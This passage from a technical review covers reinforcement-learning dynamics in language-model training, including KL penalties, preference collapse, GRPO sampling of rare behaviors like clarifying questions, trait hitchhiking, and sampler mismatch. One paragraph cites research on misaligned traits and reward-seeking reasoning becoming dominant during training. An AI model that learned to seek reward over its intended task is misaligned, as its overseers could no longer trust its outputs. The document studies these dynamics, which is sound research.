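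Skipping the penalty doesn't reliably improve accuracy. In the math experiments by Yao and colleagues, GRPO's usual penalty improved pass@16 on all six benchmarks for a 4-billion-parameter model and reduced it on all six for a 30-billion-parameter one.

### Preference data

The same formulas explain how RLHF can turn a mild preference into a nearly universal behavior. If annotators choose a direct answer over a clarifying question 60% of the time, the reward gap is 0.41, as in the earlier hedging example, and the best policy under reverse KL multiplies the odds of asking by

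$$\left(\frac{0.4}{0.6}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

If the reference policy outputs the question half the time, the trained policy outputs it 40% of the time at β = 1, which matches the share of annotators' choices that favored it. At β = 0.1, the rate falls to 1.7%. Researchers call this loss of minority preferences *preference collapse*. It is worse when the reference policy rarely outputs the question. If the reference rate is 2%, the trained policy's rate is 1.3% at β = 1 and 0.035% at β = 0.1.

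DPO behaves the same way because it uses the reverse KL formula in place of a separate reward model. It treats $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ as a response's reward and fits that reward to the annotators' choices. Li and colleagues point to *f*-DPO and *f*-PO, which replace reverse KL with other divergences. With forward KL, the implied reward is $-\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi$, and the rate at β = 0.1 would be about 0.4% instead of 0.035%. Because DPO learns from a fixed set of pairs, the actual rate also depends on which clarifying questions those pairs contain.

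### Errors in estimating the divergence

The penalty that a program applies may differ from the one its developer intended. Training software estimates the divergence from sampled tokens. Let $r_t = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t)/\pi(y_t)$ for the token at position $t$, given the text before it. The two most common estimators of reverse KL are

$$k_1 = -\log r_t \qquad\qquad k_3 = r_t - 1 - \log r_t$$

Both are correct on average when the tokens come from the current policy. However, as Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) show in *A Comedy of Estimators*, a correct estimate of the divergence can still produce the wrong gradient. A program can subtract the estimate from the reward as a fixed number or add it to the loss and differentiate it. Shah and colleagues tested all four combinations on math problems with Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B:

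| Estimator | Where the program puts it | Average effect of the penalty | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ | Reward | Correct reverse KL gradient | Stable |
| $k_1$ | Loss | None, only added noise | Often unstable |
| $k_3$ | Reward | Wrong gradient | Partial or complete collapse |
| $k_3$ | Loss | Forward KL gradient at each token | Stable |

The last combination is the usual one in GRPO, so many runs that developers describe as using reverse KL follow something closer to a forward KL gradient. If the first token decides whether a response asks or answers, the forward KL formula applies, and the rate at β = 0.01 would be 0.18% rather than one in a million. But the penalty can bring questions back only when the policy samples one. Once the rate has fallen to 0.01%, one response in 10,000 opens with a question, and that response gets a weight of $0.02/0.0001 = 200$.

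Shah and colleagues recommend putting $k_1$ in the reward, which also gave better scores than $k_3$ in the loss. For Qwen at β = 0.05, scores were on average 6% higher in relative terms on math and 19% higher on science questions outside the training subject. But training collapsed when Yao and colleagues put the penalty in the reward, probably because they added it before GRPO divided the rewards by their standard deviation within each group, so the penalty affected the rescaling. Shah and colleagues used an algorithm that subtracts an average but doesn't rescale. FRPO avoids the problem by adding its penalty after the rescaling.

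A developer can test the penalty alone by starting from a checkpoint that asks too rarely and giving every response the same reward. If the penalty works, the rate of asking should slowly return toward 2%, provided the policy still asks often enough for questions to appear in the samples. With $k_1$ in the loss, the rate should only drift at random.

### Choosing β

The formulas also work in reverse, from the lowest acceptable rate to the smallest β that allows it. Let $\rho$ be the reference rate, $m$ the lowest acceptable rate and $\Delta$ the amount by which the alternatives outscore a question. Then

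$$\text{reverse: } \beta \ge \frac{\Delta}{\log\frac{\rho}{1-\rho} - \log\frac{m}{1-m}} \qquad \text{forward: } \beta \ge \frac{\Delta}{\frac{\rho}{m} - \frac{1-\rho}{1-m}}$$

For a reference rate of 2% and a reward gap of 0.1, the smallest values are:

| Lowest acceptable rate | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| 0.5% | 0.071 | 0.033 |
| 0.1% | 0.033 | 0.005 |

Doubling the reward gap doubles every value of β. If the gap is zero or favors the question, any positive β works. If the reference rate is already too low, no penalty will raise it. Dymetman uses the same reverse KL relation to replace β with a target success rate, because the same β affects different models differently. To reach 90% correct answers, the formula gives β = 0.23 for a model that starts at 10% and β = 0.45 for one that starts at 50%.

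The gap in these formulas has to be the one the algorithm uses, and GRPO changes the gap when it rescales rewards. In a group with seven direct answers that earn 1 and one question that earns 0.9, the question's rescaled score is −2.65. If the question earns 0.99, its score is still −2.65, because the standard deviation shrinks along with the gap. Narrowing the gap therefore doesn't help in such a group unless it closes completely. A developer who wants to rely on these formulas should use an algorithm that subtracts the group's average without dividing by its standard deviation.

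A β large enough to protect the question may also slow learning. In theory, a model could still go from 50% correct answers to 99.9% at β = 0.14. But when Li and colleagues raised the weight of their reverse KL penalty above 0.02, the model learned no better than a baseline without the penalty, and Shah and colleagues generally got higher scores with smaller values of β. At β = 0.02, reverse KL keeps the rate above 1% only if the reward gap is at most 0.014. Fixing the reward is therefore usually better than using a strong penalty. Where the reward can't be fixed, the developer can apply a stronger penalty only to ambiguous prompts, so that the model's answers to math and coding problems can change more freely.

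Reward gaps also vary between prompts, so a β based on the average gap will be too small for the prompts where questions score worst. A short trial run can test the chosen β. Training usually stops before it reaches the best policy, so the measured rate of questions should be between the reference rate and the rate that the formula predicts. If it falls far below the prediction, the software may be estimating the divergence incorrectly or rescaling the rewards, or the policy may be producing too few questions for training to learn from. A stronger penalty may not fix these problems.

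## Sampling enough attempts for rare behavior to be learned

If a model asks a clarifying question in 2% of rollouts, most groups of eight rollouts contain none, so a reward for asking has nothing to reinforce in those groups. Most experiments on this problem measured correct math solutions. A few measured words in a model's reasoning or a small model's deference to hints, but none measured clarifying questions, refusals or hedged answers.

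### One GRPO update

GRPO, the algorithm that trained Abstain-R1, compares rollouts for the same prompt with each other. One update goes as follows:

1. The current policy writes $K$ rollouts for each prompt in a batch.
2. A checker or reward model gives each rollout $i$ a reward $R_i$.
3. The program converts each reward into an *advantage*, $A_i = (R_i - \bar{R})/\sigma_R$, where $\bar{R}$ is the group's average reward and $\sigma_R$ its standard deviation.
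4. A gradient step makes every token more likely in rollouts with a positive advantage and less likely in rollouts with a negative one, in proportion to $A_i$.
5. If the program takes several steps on the same rollouts, it *clips* the ratio of each token's new probability to its old one, for example to between 0.8 and 1.2. Moving the token further in the rewarded direction then earns nothing.

Suppose a model earns one point for asking a clarifying question about an ambiguous request and zero for guessing. In a group of eight responses with one question, the question has an advantage of 2.65 and each guess has an advantage of −0.38. If all eight are guesses, every reward is zero, so every advantage is zero and the reward does not update the model.

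Groups in which every attempt gets the same reward are common even in math. In *EP-GRPO*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) logged a GRPO run on competition problems with groups of eight and found identical rewards at 58.8% of the 16,882 training steps. The share rose from 53.6% early in training to 61.8% late. If the rewarded behavior were instead asking a question, and the policy did so in 2% of attempts, the share would start at 85%.

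GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, whatever it contributed. Yu and colleagues had a language model judge individual reasoning steps without seeing whether the final answer was right. In wrong answers, 51.5% of the steps were correct, yet GRPO made them less likely along with the mistakes. It would also make a remark like "this depends on which film you mean" less likely whenever the answer after it was wrong.

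### How many groups contain a question

If a behavior has rate $p$, the chance that a group contains it at least once is $1 - (1-p)^K$:

| Behavior rate | $K = 8$ | $K = 16$ | $K = 64$ | $K = 256$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 83% | 97% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 2% | 15% | 28% | 73% | 99% |
| 0.2% | 1.6% | 3.2% | 12% | 40% |
| 0.02% | 0.16% | 0.32% | 1.3% | 5.0% |

The table overstates the benefit of larger groups because they also take more compute. With 6,400 rollouts on ambiguous prompts, the policy asks 128 questions on average, whether the rollouts form 800 groups of 8 or 100 groups of 64. If the algorithm only subtracts the group's average, the total push toward asking is nearly the same, about 110 with groups of 8 and 123 with groups of 64. A developer with a fixed budget would then gain about as much from collecting more ambiguous prompts as from using larger groups. GRPO also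 divides by the standard deviation, which gives a lone question an advantage of $\sqrt{K-1}$, or 2.65 in a group of 8 and 7.9 in a group of 64. This makes the total push about 2.3 times as large with the bigger groups.

### When the question earns as much as an answer

Rare behavior can also become rarer relative to common behavior that earns the same reward. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) explains in four steps how this happens when several kinds of response count as correct.

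It begins with *sampling bias*. A group contains a response of kind $y$ about $K\pi(y)$ times on average, so in groups of eight, a right answer with probability 45% appears 3.6 times and a 2% question 0.16 times. The next step is *gradient amplification*. All correct rollouts share one advantage, $A^+$, so the total push on each kind averages $K A^+ \pi(y)$, or 22.5 times as much for the answer as for the question. As a result, the *ratio diverges*. With learning rate $\eta$, the expected change in one update is

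$$\mathbb{E}\left[\Delta \log\frac{\pi(y_1)}{\pi(y_2)}\right] = \eta\, A^+ K \left[\pi(y_1) - \pi(y_2)\right]$$

This is positive whenever $y_1$ is the more common of the two, and it grows as the gap widens. Once the rarer kind's probability falls well below $1/K$, almost no group contains it. Lochab and colleagues conclude that it then gets effectively no gradient and cannot recover.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* derives nearly the same equation for training without sampling error, so drawing more rollouts would not remove the drift. To get a rough idea of the drift's size, suppose a policy has one logit for each of three behaviors and starts with 49% right answers, 49% wrong answers and 2% clarifying questions. Right answers and questions each earn one point, and wrong answers earn none. If training follows the exact gradient, questions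 fall to 0.43% of responses despite their full reward by the time 1% of responses are wrong, and to 0.14% by the time 0.1% are wrong.

The drift depends on the assumptions. It slows as wrong answers disappear, because the advantage of a correct response shrinks toward zero. It also comes from taking gradient steps on separate logits. If each update instead multiplied a response's probability by a factor that depended only on its reward, right answers and questions would keep their original ratio. Real models share parameters between responses, so neither update rule describes them exactly. Lochab and colleagues also left out the divergence penalty, which would favor the original ratio between equally rewarded responses.

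The loss may not be permanent. Lochab and colleagues argue that the probability of an unsampled response must fall because the sampled ones gain. In the toy model, that holds if the policy usually answers correctly. If it is usually wrong, lowering the probability of wrong answers raises the probability of all other responses, including questions that no rollout contained. Even if only 0.02% of rollouts contain a question, about one in 625 groups of eight rollouts will include one. Recovery from that rate would be very slow, but a large run has many groups, and learning to ask on one prompt can carry over to others.

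To test their account, Lochab and colleagues trained a small policy that chose from a fixed list of outputs, three of them correct. The sample counts, update sizes and widening ratios all matched the equations, and the policy eventually concentrated on the correct output that had been most probable at the start. When the three correct outputs began with equal probabilities, GRPO still collapsed onto one of them at random.

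Their remedy, UCPO, adds a penalty for uneven use of the correct responses:

$$\log Z - \tau\, \mathrm{KL}(u \,\|\, q)$$

Here $Z$ is the total probability of a correct response, $q$ is the policy's distribution over correct responses, $u$ is the uniform distribution over them, and $\tau$ sets the strength. In practice, UCPO moves part of the advantage from probable correct rollouts to improbable ones. If a group has two correct rollouts and one is nine times as probable as the other, GRPO splits the advantage equally between them, while UCPO with $\tau = 0.5$ gives 30% to the more probable one and 70% to the other.

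The table shows averages over five math benchmarks. The last column is for GRPO with an entropy bonus added to the advantages.

| Model | Solved in one attempt, GRPO → UCPO | Solved in 64 attempts, GRPO → UCPO | Solved in 64 attempts, entropy bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 1.5B | 41.8% → 39.7% | 74.8% → 78.3% | 75.5% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B | 47.4% → 47.6% | 79.7% → 83.3% | 83.1% |
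| Qwen2.5 7B | 34.1% → 33.9% | 68.4% → 73.2% | 72.4% |

UCPO solved 3.5 to 4.8 percentage points more problems in 64 attempts than GRPO did, but on the two 7B models the entropy bonus came within a point of UCPO. The largest gain that Lochab and colleagues highlight, ten points on AIME 2024, is three of 30 problems. UCPO's advantage is clearer on a more direct measure, which counts how many of the mathematical expressions in a correct solution are missing from the other correct solutions to the same problem. The average was 0.182 for GRPO, 0.181 with the entropy bonus and 0.215 for UCPO.

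These results all concern correct solutions. UCPO would protect a clarifying question only if the checker accepted it as correct. Its formula also uses the probability of each exact response, while the theory groups responses by strategy. If two rollouts had log-probabilities of −100 and −110, inverse-probability weighting would give the second about 22,000 times the weight of the first, and the difference could come from length or odd wording as easily as from a rare strategy.

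### Behavior that the reward ignores

Hedging can rise or fall in training even if the reward never takes it into account. Let $s(y)$ be 1 if a response hedges and 0 if it doesn't, so that the hedging rate is $T = \mathbb{E}_\pi[s]$. Let $\omega(y) = \pi'(y)/\pi(y)$ be the factor by which an update changes a response's probability. The new rate is

$$T' = \sum_y \pi'(y)\,s(y) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,\omega(y)\,s(y) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[\omega s]$$

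The new probabilities must also sum to one, so $\mathbb{E}_\pi[\omega] = 1$, and therefore

$$\Delta T = \mathbb{E}_\pi[\omega s] - \mathbb{E}_\pi[\omega]\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[s] = \mathrm{Cov}_\pi(\omega, s)$$

The hedging rate changes by the covariance between hedging and the reweighting. This is a form of the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970 to describe how natural selection changes the average value of a trait. The full equation has another term for traits whose score can change between checkpoints even for the same response, such as a measurement of the model's activations. That term is zero here because whether a written response hedges doesn't change.

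Suppose a policy hedges 8% of its answers to a question and gives the other 92% outright. The hedged answers are right 30% of the time and the outright ones 70%, perhaps because the policy tends to hedge when its reasoning has gone badly. The checker ignores hedges. If an update makes each wrong response 10% less likely, each right one becomes about 5% more likely to compensate, and the new hedging rate is

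$$0.08 \times (0.3 \times 1.05 + 0.7 \times 0.9) = 7.56\%$$

If training continues this way until no wrong answers remain, hedging falls to 3.6%. Part of this drop is harmless, because hedging is less useful when the policy is always right on these prompts. But a network may also learn that answers without hedging get more reward, and stop hedging on new questions where it is no more accurate than before.

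The correlation has to hold within a prompt. Training doesn't change how often each prompt comes up, so $\omega$ averages one on every prompt, and only the covariance among responses to the same prompt affects how often a behavior occurs. Suppose a policy hedges 2% of the time on an easy question that it gets right 90% of the time, and 14% of the time on a hard one that it gets right 20% of the time. If its accuracy on each question is the same whether or not it hedges, an update that only favors right answers over wrong ones leaves the hedging rate unchanged. Over both questions, however, hedged answers are right 29% of the time and the others 57%. A developer checking whether hedging is at risk should therefore compare hedged and unhedged answers to the same prompt, because pooling the whole batch can give a false alarm.

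Soubki, Tan and Cranmer derive this account for language models in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) and call the effect *trait hitchhiking*. In one experiment, they trained Qwen2.5 0.5B on multiple-choice arithmetic, with prompts that could include another person's suggested answer, and rewarded only correct answers. When the suggestions in training were right at least half the time, the model followed almost every wrong suggestion in the test by the end of training. When they were right 10% or 25% of the time, or there were none, wrong suggestions had almost no effect by the end. The cumulative covariance matched the measured change to within 0.033.

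A weak model can earn reward by following suggestions that are usually right, so this deference itself contributed to reward. A second experiment is closer to the hedging case. Soubki and colleagues tracked 15 internal features of Qwen3.5 2B during 20 updates on grade-school math. Features that correlated positively with reward at the start generally became more active, and those that correlated negatively became less active. The predicted and measured changes had a correlation of 0.98. This is a good check on their sampling method, but the equation itself could hardly fail because it is an identity. As they acknowledge, the equation accounts for changes between existing checkpoints and does not forecast later ones.

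Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces *Trait Selection Decomposition*, a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The paper focuses mainly on misaligned traits and reports testing the framework on several reinforcement learning pipelines. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to explore one such pressure. In the model, reward-seeking reasoning that starts out very rare can still become dominant if training is diverse enough.

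A behavior that starts out rare can therefore still be learned, but it has to earn reward in many contexts. A clarifying question, for example, earns reward only when a request is ambiguous. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) describes a similar risk in RLVR, where training can make a correct strategy less likely because it is less general than competing strategies.

### "Perhaps," "wait" and "however"

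*Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) offers some evidence on how training can remove expressions of doubt. Huang, Xu and colleagues tracked the words "but," "wait," "perhaps," "alternatively" and "however" in Qwen3 14B's reasoning while training it on math. At the start, these words were often among the least probable tokens the model sampled. After 256 steps of GRPO, they appeared mainly where the model was already almost certain to write them, so "wait" had become routine and was no longer an occasional change of direction.

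The penalty on wrong answers seems to be responsible. Huang and colleagues found these improbable words far more often in rollouts with negative advantages, where GRPO lowers every token. Their method, Lp-Reg, protects a token if it meets three conditions:

- It is among the least probable 1% of the tokens sampled in the batch (0.5% for a larger model).
- Its probability is more than 2% of the top token's, which is meant to exclude noise.
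- Its rollout has a negative advantage.

At those positions, the program removes the presumed noise from the policy's distribution, rescales the rest, and adds a forward KL penalty for moving away from the result. The table gives average accuracy on five math benchmarks, using the best score each method reached during training. Each run took one gradient step per batch of rollouts.

| Model | GRPO | GRPO with entropy bonus | Lp-Reg |
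|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 57.4% | 50.4% | 60.2% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 48.6% | 23.3% | 52.5% |

Lp-Reg collapsed when Huang and colleagues removed its noise filter, and it did worse with reverse KL. The collapse is good evidence that many low-probability tokens aren't worth keeping.

It is doubtful that "perhaps" in reasoning counts as hedging. "Perhaps we can factor this" proposes a next step and doesn't indicate how reliable the final answer is. The user may never see the reasoning, and Kirichenko and colleagues found in AbstentionBench that doubts expressed there often don't reach the answer. Still, a policy that never writes "perhaps the user means another film" may be less likely to ask which film the user means. Huang and colleagues didn't measure hedges in final answers, so their results show only the loss of one possible route to hedging.

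The results also show why an auditor shouldn't simply count hedging words. A model could write "perhaps" in every response, whether or not it was uncertain. An auditor would learn more by comparing how often final answers hedge on questions the model usually gets right and on questions it usually gets wrong.

Lp-Reg would give a clarifying question little protection. If the most probable opening has a probability of 0.9, the noise cutoff is 0.018. A question whose opening has a probability of 0.02 would just pass the filter, but it would be discarded if that probability fell slightly or were split equally between two openings. The method also acts only on tokens in sampled rollouts, so it can reduce a penalty on the question but can't help when no rollout contains one.

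### Getting the question into the group

Finding rare behavior by sampling larger groups takes a lot of compute, so a developer might first look for prompts on which the behavior is already common. If the policy asks a question 20% of the time on some ambiguous prompts, 83% of groups of eight will contain at least one question. Training on these prompts may also make the policy ask more often where asking is rarer, but the developer has to check this on prompts kept out of training. Adding unanswerable problems served a similar purpose for abstention.

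Raising the behavior's rate before reinforcement learning also makes it appear in more of the sampled attempts. Supervised fine-tuning on a few hundred examples might raise the rate from 2% to 20%, and the rich-get-richer drift would then start from a much more favorable rate. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* studies how the starting policy affects training and finds similar dynamics, in which early advantages compound.

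*Seeded rollouts* put the behavior into the group directly. In the invented audit described earlier, the model asked in about 70% of cases when the prompt invited questions. A developer could generate one of the eight rollouts with that invitation and then train on it as a response to the ordinary prompt. The chance of at least one question in the group becomes

$$1 - 0.98^7 \times 0.3 = 74\%$$

This matches a group of 64 ordinary rollouts while using about an eighth of the compute. With two seeded rollouts, the figure is 92%.

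The invited model, not the ordinary policy, wrote the seeded question. A training program can correct for this by multiplying the question's gradient by the ordinary policy's probability of writing it divided by the invited model's, which is about 0.02/0.7, or 3%. The updates then average the same as without seeding but depend less on luck. Without the correction, the model learns to ask the question much faster, but it is partly imitating the invited model, as in self-distillation, and the reward only determines how strongly.

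*Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* argues for such interventions in general because exploration determines which behaviors the reward evaluates. The developer should therefore also seed needless questions on clear prompts. If the policy rarely asks them during training, the reward has few chances to discourage them, and the policy may learn from the ambiguous prompts to ask about everything.

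None of this helps if asking the question earns a lower reward than answering directly. In that case, more samples give the algorithm more opportunities to remove the behavior of asking.

### Changing the update

A bonus for rare responses increases the effect of the few questions that do appear. IPS-GRPO, the method in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, divides each reward by the share of the group with the same outcome. In a group with one question and seven direct answers, this multiplies the question's reward by eight and each answer's by 8/7. On a grid with four equally good destinations, a policy trained with GRPO ended up going almost always to one, while a policy trained with IPS-GRPO visited all four.

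Using a program to count outcomes by behavior avoids UCPO's dependence on exact wording. But the method aims for a policy in which each behavior's probability is proportional to its reward. If questions and answers earn the same reward, the target policy asks half the time. If a needless question on a clear prompt earns 0.5 and an answer earns 1, it asks one third of the time. Any harmful response with a positive reward would also get a share. The method therefore needs a reward of zero for everything the developer doesn't want.

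Soubki and colleagues suggest countering hitchhiking by subtracting a penalty for an undesirable trait from the reward. For a desirable trait, the developer would add a bonus. In the example above, hedged answers earned 0.4 less than outright ones on average, so a bonus of 0.4 for hedging would close the gap. But a right answer would then earn 1.4 if hedged and 1 if outright, which encourages the policy to hedge even when it has no doubt. A reward for accurate confidence, such as the Brier-score reward described earlier, does not create this incentive when its weight is well chosen.

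Clipping matters only when a program takes several gradient steps on the same rollouts. With an upper limit of 1.2, a token with a probability of 0.02 can rise to about 0.024 in one batch before clipping stops its reward from raising it further, while a token at 0.9 never reaches the limit. *Clip-Higher*, from the DAPO algorithm, raises the upper limit so that rare tokens can gain faster. On Qwen3 14B, with eight steps per batch, Huang and colleagues got 56.2% with Clip-Higher and 51.1% with ordinary clipping. Ordinary GRPO with one step per batch did better than both, at 57.4%, but on the 32B model Clip-Higher did better than GRPO, 51.5% to 48.6%.

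For the clarifying question, the limit is a minor obstacle. Even with a relative increase of only 20% per batch, the probability of its opening could rise from 2% to 50% in about 18 batches, if enough rollouts contained it. DAPO's other main idea, *dynamic sampling*, is more relevant. It discards groups with identical rewards and samples new ones until the batch is full. If only questions earn reward, every group in the batch then contains a question. At a 2% question rate, this requires generating about 6.7 groups of eight for each one kept.

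Entropy bonuses are the least selective remedy because they reward spreading probability over any options, good or bad. Apart from a constant, an entropy bonus is a reverse KL penalty with a uniform reference policy, so the best policy gives each option a probability proportional to $\exp(R/\tau)$, where $\tau$ is now the weight of the bonus. If one good token has a reward of 1 and 100,000 bad tokens have a reward of 0, the bad tokens' combined probability is 0.02% at $\tau = 0.05$ and 82% at $\tau = 0.1$.

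That sensitivity may explain why the experiments disagree. The bonus used by Huang and colleagues made irrelevant words such as "cost" and "fine" more common and caused accuracy to collapse early. In tests by Lochab and colleagues, a plain entropy bonus slightly raised accuracy in 64 attempts on all three models but reduced the variety among correct solutions from 0.182 to 0.154. Higher entropy did not reliably preserve useful rare responses in either case. In a safety-trained model, it would also raise the probability of any rare harmful responses that remained.

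The developer can decide which of these changes a run needs by logging the share of groups that contain a question and the average advantage of those questions for each batch of ambiguous prompts. If the share is near zero, the run needs more suitable prompts, a higher starting rate or seeded rollouts. If questions appear but their average advantage is negative, the developer should check the reward. If the advantage is positive but the rate still falls, the updates may be too small to offset the drift toward common responses or the effects of training on other prompts, and the developer could try a bonus by behavior.

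## Setting temperature and truncation during reinforcement learning

More rollouts help only if sampling can produce a clarifying question. Developers often sample at a temperature other than one or truncate improbable tokens, and if truncation removes the question, it will not appear however many rollouts they generate. These settings can also change the question's probability when no rollout contains one. The evidence comes almost entirely from entropy and accuracy on math problems, and none of the training experiments below measured refusals, hedges or clarifying questions.

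### Two programs, two distributions

Reinforcement learning usually uses a *sampler*, which generates the rollouts, and a separate *learner*, which computes the probability of each sampled token and updates the weights. *Sampler mismatch* means the sampler draws from a distribution $\mu$ that differs from the policy $\pi$ that the learner updates. This happens, for example, when the sampler applies top-p but the learner computes probabilities over the whole vocabulary.

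Suppose the first token decides which behavior follows in the running example. The rollouts would then show these rates:

| Sampler | Direct answer | Hedge | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1, no truncation | 90% | 8% | 2% |
| Top-p 0.95 | 91.8% | 8.2% | 0 |
| Min-p 0.1 | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Temperature 0.7 | 96.5% | 3.0% | 0.4% |
| Temperature 1.2 | 85.1% | 11.3% | 3.6% |

The first two tokens make up 98% of the probability, so sampling with top-p 0.95 drops the third. A reward for asking then has no effect on this prompt, however large the reward is. The policy might still learn to ask from responses that open like an answer and include the question later, or from other prompts where the question's opening passes the cutoff.

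### The sign law

When the sampler draws token $a$ in a rollout with advantage $A$, a gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the logits by $\eta A(e_a - \pi)$, where $e_a$ is one for the sampled token and zero for the rest, and $\pi$ is the vector of token probabilities. If $A$ is positive, the step raises the sampled token's logit and lowers every other token's logit in proportion to that token's probability.

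Now add the same constant $c$ to every advantage. Without mismatch, this has no effect on average. In units of $\eta c$, the question's logit gains 0.98 in the 2% of draws that select it and loses 0.02 in the other 98%, and the two cancel. With top-p 0.95, the sampler never draws the question, so only the losses remain. The expected change is

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta z] = \eta c\,(\mu - \pi)$$

which comes to +0.0184 for the answer, +0.0016 for the hedge and −0.02 for the question. If $\eta c = 1$, an average step lowers the question's probability from 2% to 1.93%. If $\eta c = -1$, it raises it to 2.07%. No rollout contained a question in either case.

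Wang, Steeves and Liu (2026) prove a general version in *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR*. They call a sampler *sharper* than the policy if the more probable a token already is, the more the sampler favors it. This includes top-k, top-p, min-p and temperatures below one. Under a sharper sampler, a positive shift lowers entropy and a negative shift raises it. Under a flatter sampler, such as one with a temperature above one, both effects reverse. A high temperature followed by truncation can produce either pattern.

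Positive and negative shifts also differ in speed. Under top-k, a positive shift weakens as the discarded tokens lose probability, so each halving of the question's rate takes about twice as long as the last. A negative shift gives the discarded tokens more probability, which makes the next shift stronger, and entropy can grow uncontrollably. Top-p limits this feedback because the tokens it discards never hold more than $1-p$ of the probability.

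### Why long responses matter

GRPO's advantages sum to zero within each group, so there seems to be no constant shift. But many training programs add up the loss over tokens, which gives long responses more weight. The shift that matters is the *net advantage*, an average weighted by each response's length $L_i$:

$$N = \frac{\sum_i L_i A_i}{\sum_i L_i}$$

Suppose a group has two right answers and one wrong answer, each 500 tokens long, and a fourth response that hits a 2,000-token limit before finishing. With one point per right answer, the group's average is 0.5, so the right answers have advantages of +0.5 and the other two responses have −0.5. If the program counts the over-long response as a failure, $N$ is −750/3,500, or −0.21. If the program *masks* it, keeping its zero in the average but excluding its tokens from the loss, $N$ is 250/1,500, or +0.17. Under a truncated sampler, counting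 the response as a failure pushes entropy up, while masking it pushes entropy down. Dropping the response before computing the average would make $N$ zero in this example.

Wang and colleagues tested this on Qwen3.5 2B with math problems and groups of eight. About 30% of responses reached the limit. The table shows the change in entropy per step in thousandths of a nat, the unit of entropy when using natural logarithms.

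| Sampler | Over-long responses masked | Counted as failures |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k 20, then top-p 0.95 | −9.4 | +11.9 |
| Temperature 1, no truncation | −0.4 | −1.1 |
| Temperature 1.2, not applied by the learner | +21.5 | −11.6 |

The signs of the effect match the theory, and the effect nearly disappears without mismatch. OLMo 3 7B showed the same signs under truncation, but the effect was about an eighth as large.

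In longer runs with truncation, when over-long responses were counted as failures, accuracy on problems kept out of training fell from about 46% to zero within 50 steps as entropy rose sharply. When over-long responses were masked instead, entropy fell from 0.30 to 0.07 over 100 steps while accuracy rose to between 61% and 69%. The masked run is more worrying for rare behavior, because a developer who tracked only accuracy would see an improvement while the policy became far more concentrated.

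Setting the net advantage to zero only delayed the explosion. Wang and colleagues trace the rest of the drift to wrong answers, which tend to pass through positions where the policy is less confident and truncation removes more. On a 9B model already trained for 20 steps with mismatch, though, ten more steps were too few for that to matter:

| Training for ten more steps | Accuracy (78.7% at the start) |
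|---|---|
| Truncated sampler, no correction | 75.3% |
| Truncated sampler, net advantage set to zero | 83.5% |
| Truncated sampler, learner uses the same truncation | 84.2% |
| No truncation | 84.0% |

These are averages over four runs. Part of the gain may be recovery from damage during the first 20 steps.

### How common the mismatch is

Wang and colleagues also surveyed 18 reinforcement learning frameworks and 123 technical reports and public recipes. They left out 18 of the reports when estimating how common mismatch is, because they had collected those specifically from frameworks that truncate by default. Of the other 105 reports, 50 didn't disclose their training sampler. Among the 55 that did, seven (13%) had an uncorrected mismatch. Most reports on large models were among the 50, so the 13% figure is weak evidence about commercial models.

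Default settings are one source of the problem. By default, the framework ROLL samples at temperature 0.95 with top-p 0.7 and top-k 50, but its learner applies none of these settings. In the running example, top-p 0.7 would leave only direct answers. In another framework, the sampler can take top-k 20 from a file that comes with the model, even if the developer never sets it.

### Removing the mismatch

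The simplest correction is to sample at temperature one without truncation. If the developer wants another temperature, the learner can divide its logits by that temperature before computing probabilities. At temperature 0.7, this scaling removed 98% of the difference between masking and failing.

For truncation, the learner can replay the *sampling mask*, as DeepSeek (2025) describes in its report on DeepSeek-V3.2. The sampler records which tokens it kept at each position. The learner then gives all other tokens zero probability and rescales the probabilities of the kept tokens to sum to one, so the sampler and learner both use 91.8% and 8.2% in the example. DeepSeek truncates to keep extremely improbable tokens from becoming training targets, and it found that top-p with mask replay helped keep the model's language consistent.

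*Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* (Marek and Ryabinin, 2026) proposes score centering, which subtracts the average update that a constant advantage would cause. Under truncation, this is mathematically the same as replaying the mask, but it also works for mismatches that don't come from sampling settings, such as a sampler that uses less precise numbers than the learner or slightly older weights. Marek and Ryabinin explain that these small differences add up because each step pulls the learner toward the sampler, but the sampler then receives the learner's new weights, so the gap never closes.

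Many programs instead use importance ratios, which multiply each sampled token's update by $\pi/\mu$. This works for temperature, because a tempered sampler can still draw every token. Under truncation, every kept token has the same ratio, equal to the total probability of the kept tokens. In the example the ratio is 0.98, so the question's expected loss shrinks only from 0.02 to 0.0196. Reweighting the sampled tokens cannot restore the missing gains of a token that the sampler never draws. In the 2B experiments, token-level ratios left 98% of the difference between masking and failing. Taking four clipped gradient steps per batch made the difference seven times as large.

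Of these corrections, only turning truncation off lets the policy sample the question again. Mask replay stops the drift, but the question's logit then gets no direct update, whatever the reward. Mask replay also prevents training on seeded questions if the learner recomputes the mask from the ordinary policy, because the mask gives those questions zero probability. A developer who needs truncation for math could turn it off only for ambiguous prompts.

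### Lower temperatures

Sampling at a lower temperature can make training more stable. In *Cool the Sampler, Not the Learner* (Pan, 2026), Qwen2.5 Math 1.5B trained on grade-school math while the sampler received new weights only once every 192 updates. With the sampler and learner both at temperature 1, accuracy collapsed in all three runs just before the sampler received new weights. With the sampler at 0.8, the learner still at 1, and importance ratios correcting for the difference, every run was stable and ended at about 85% accuracy. Without the ratios, runs with the cooler sampler collapsed even when it received new weights twice as often.

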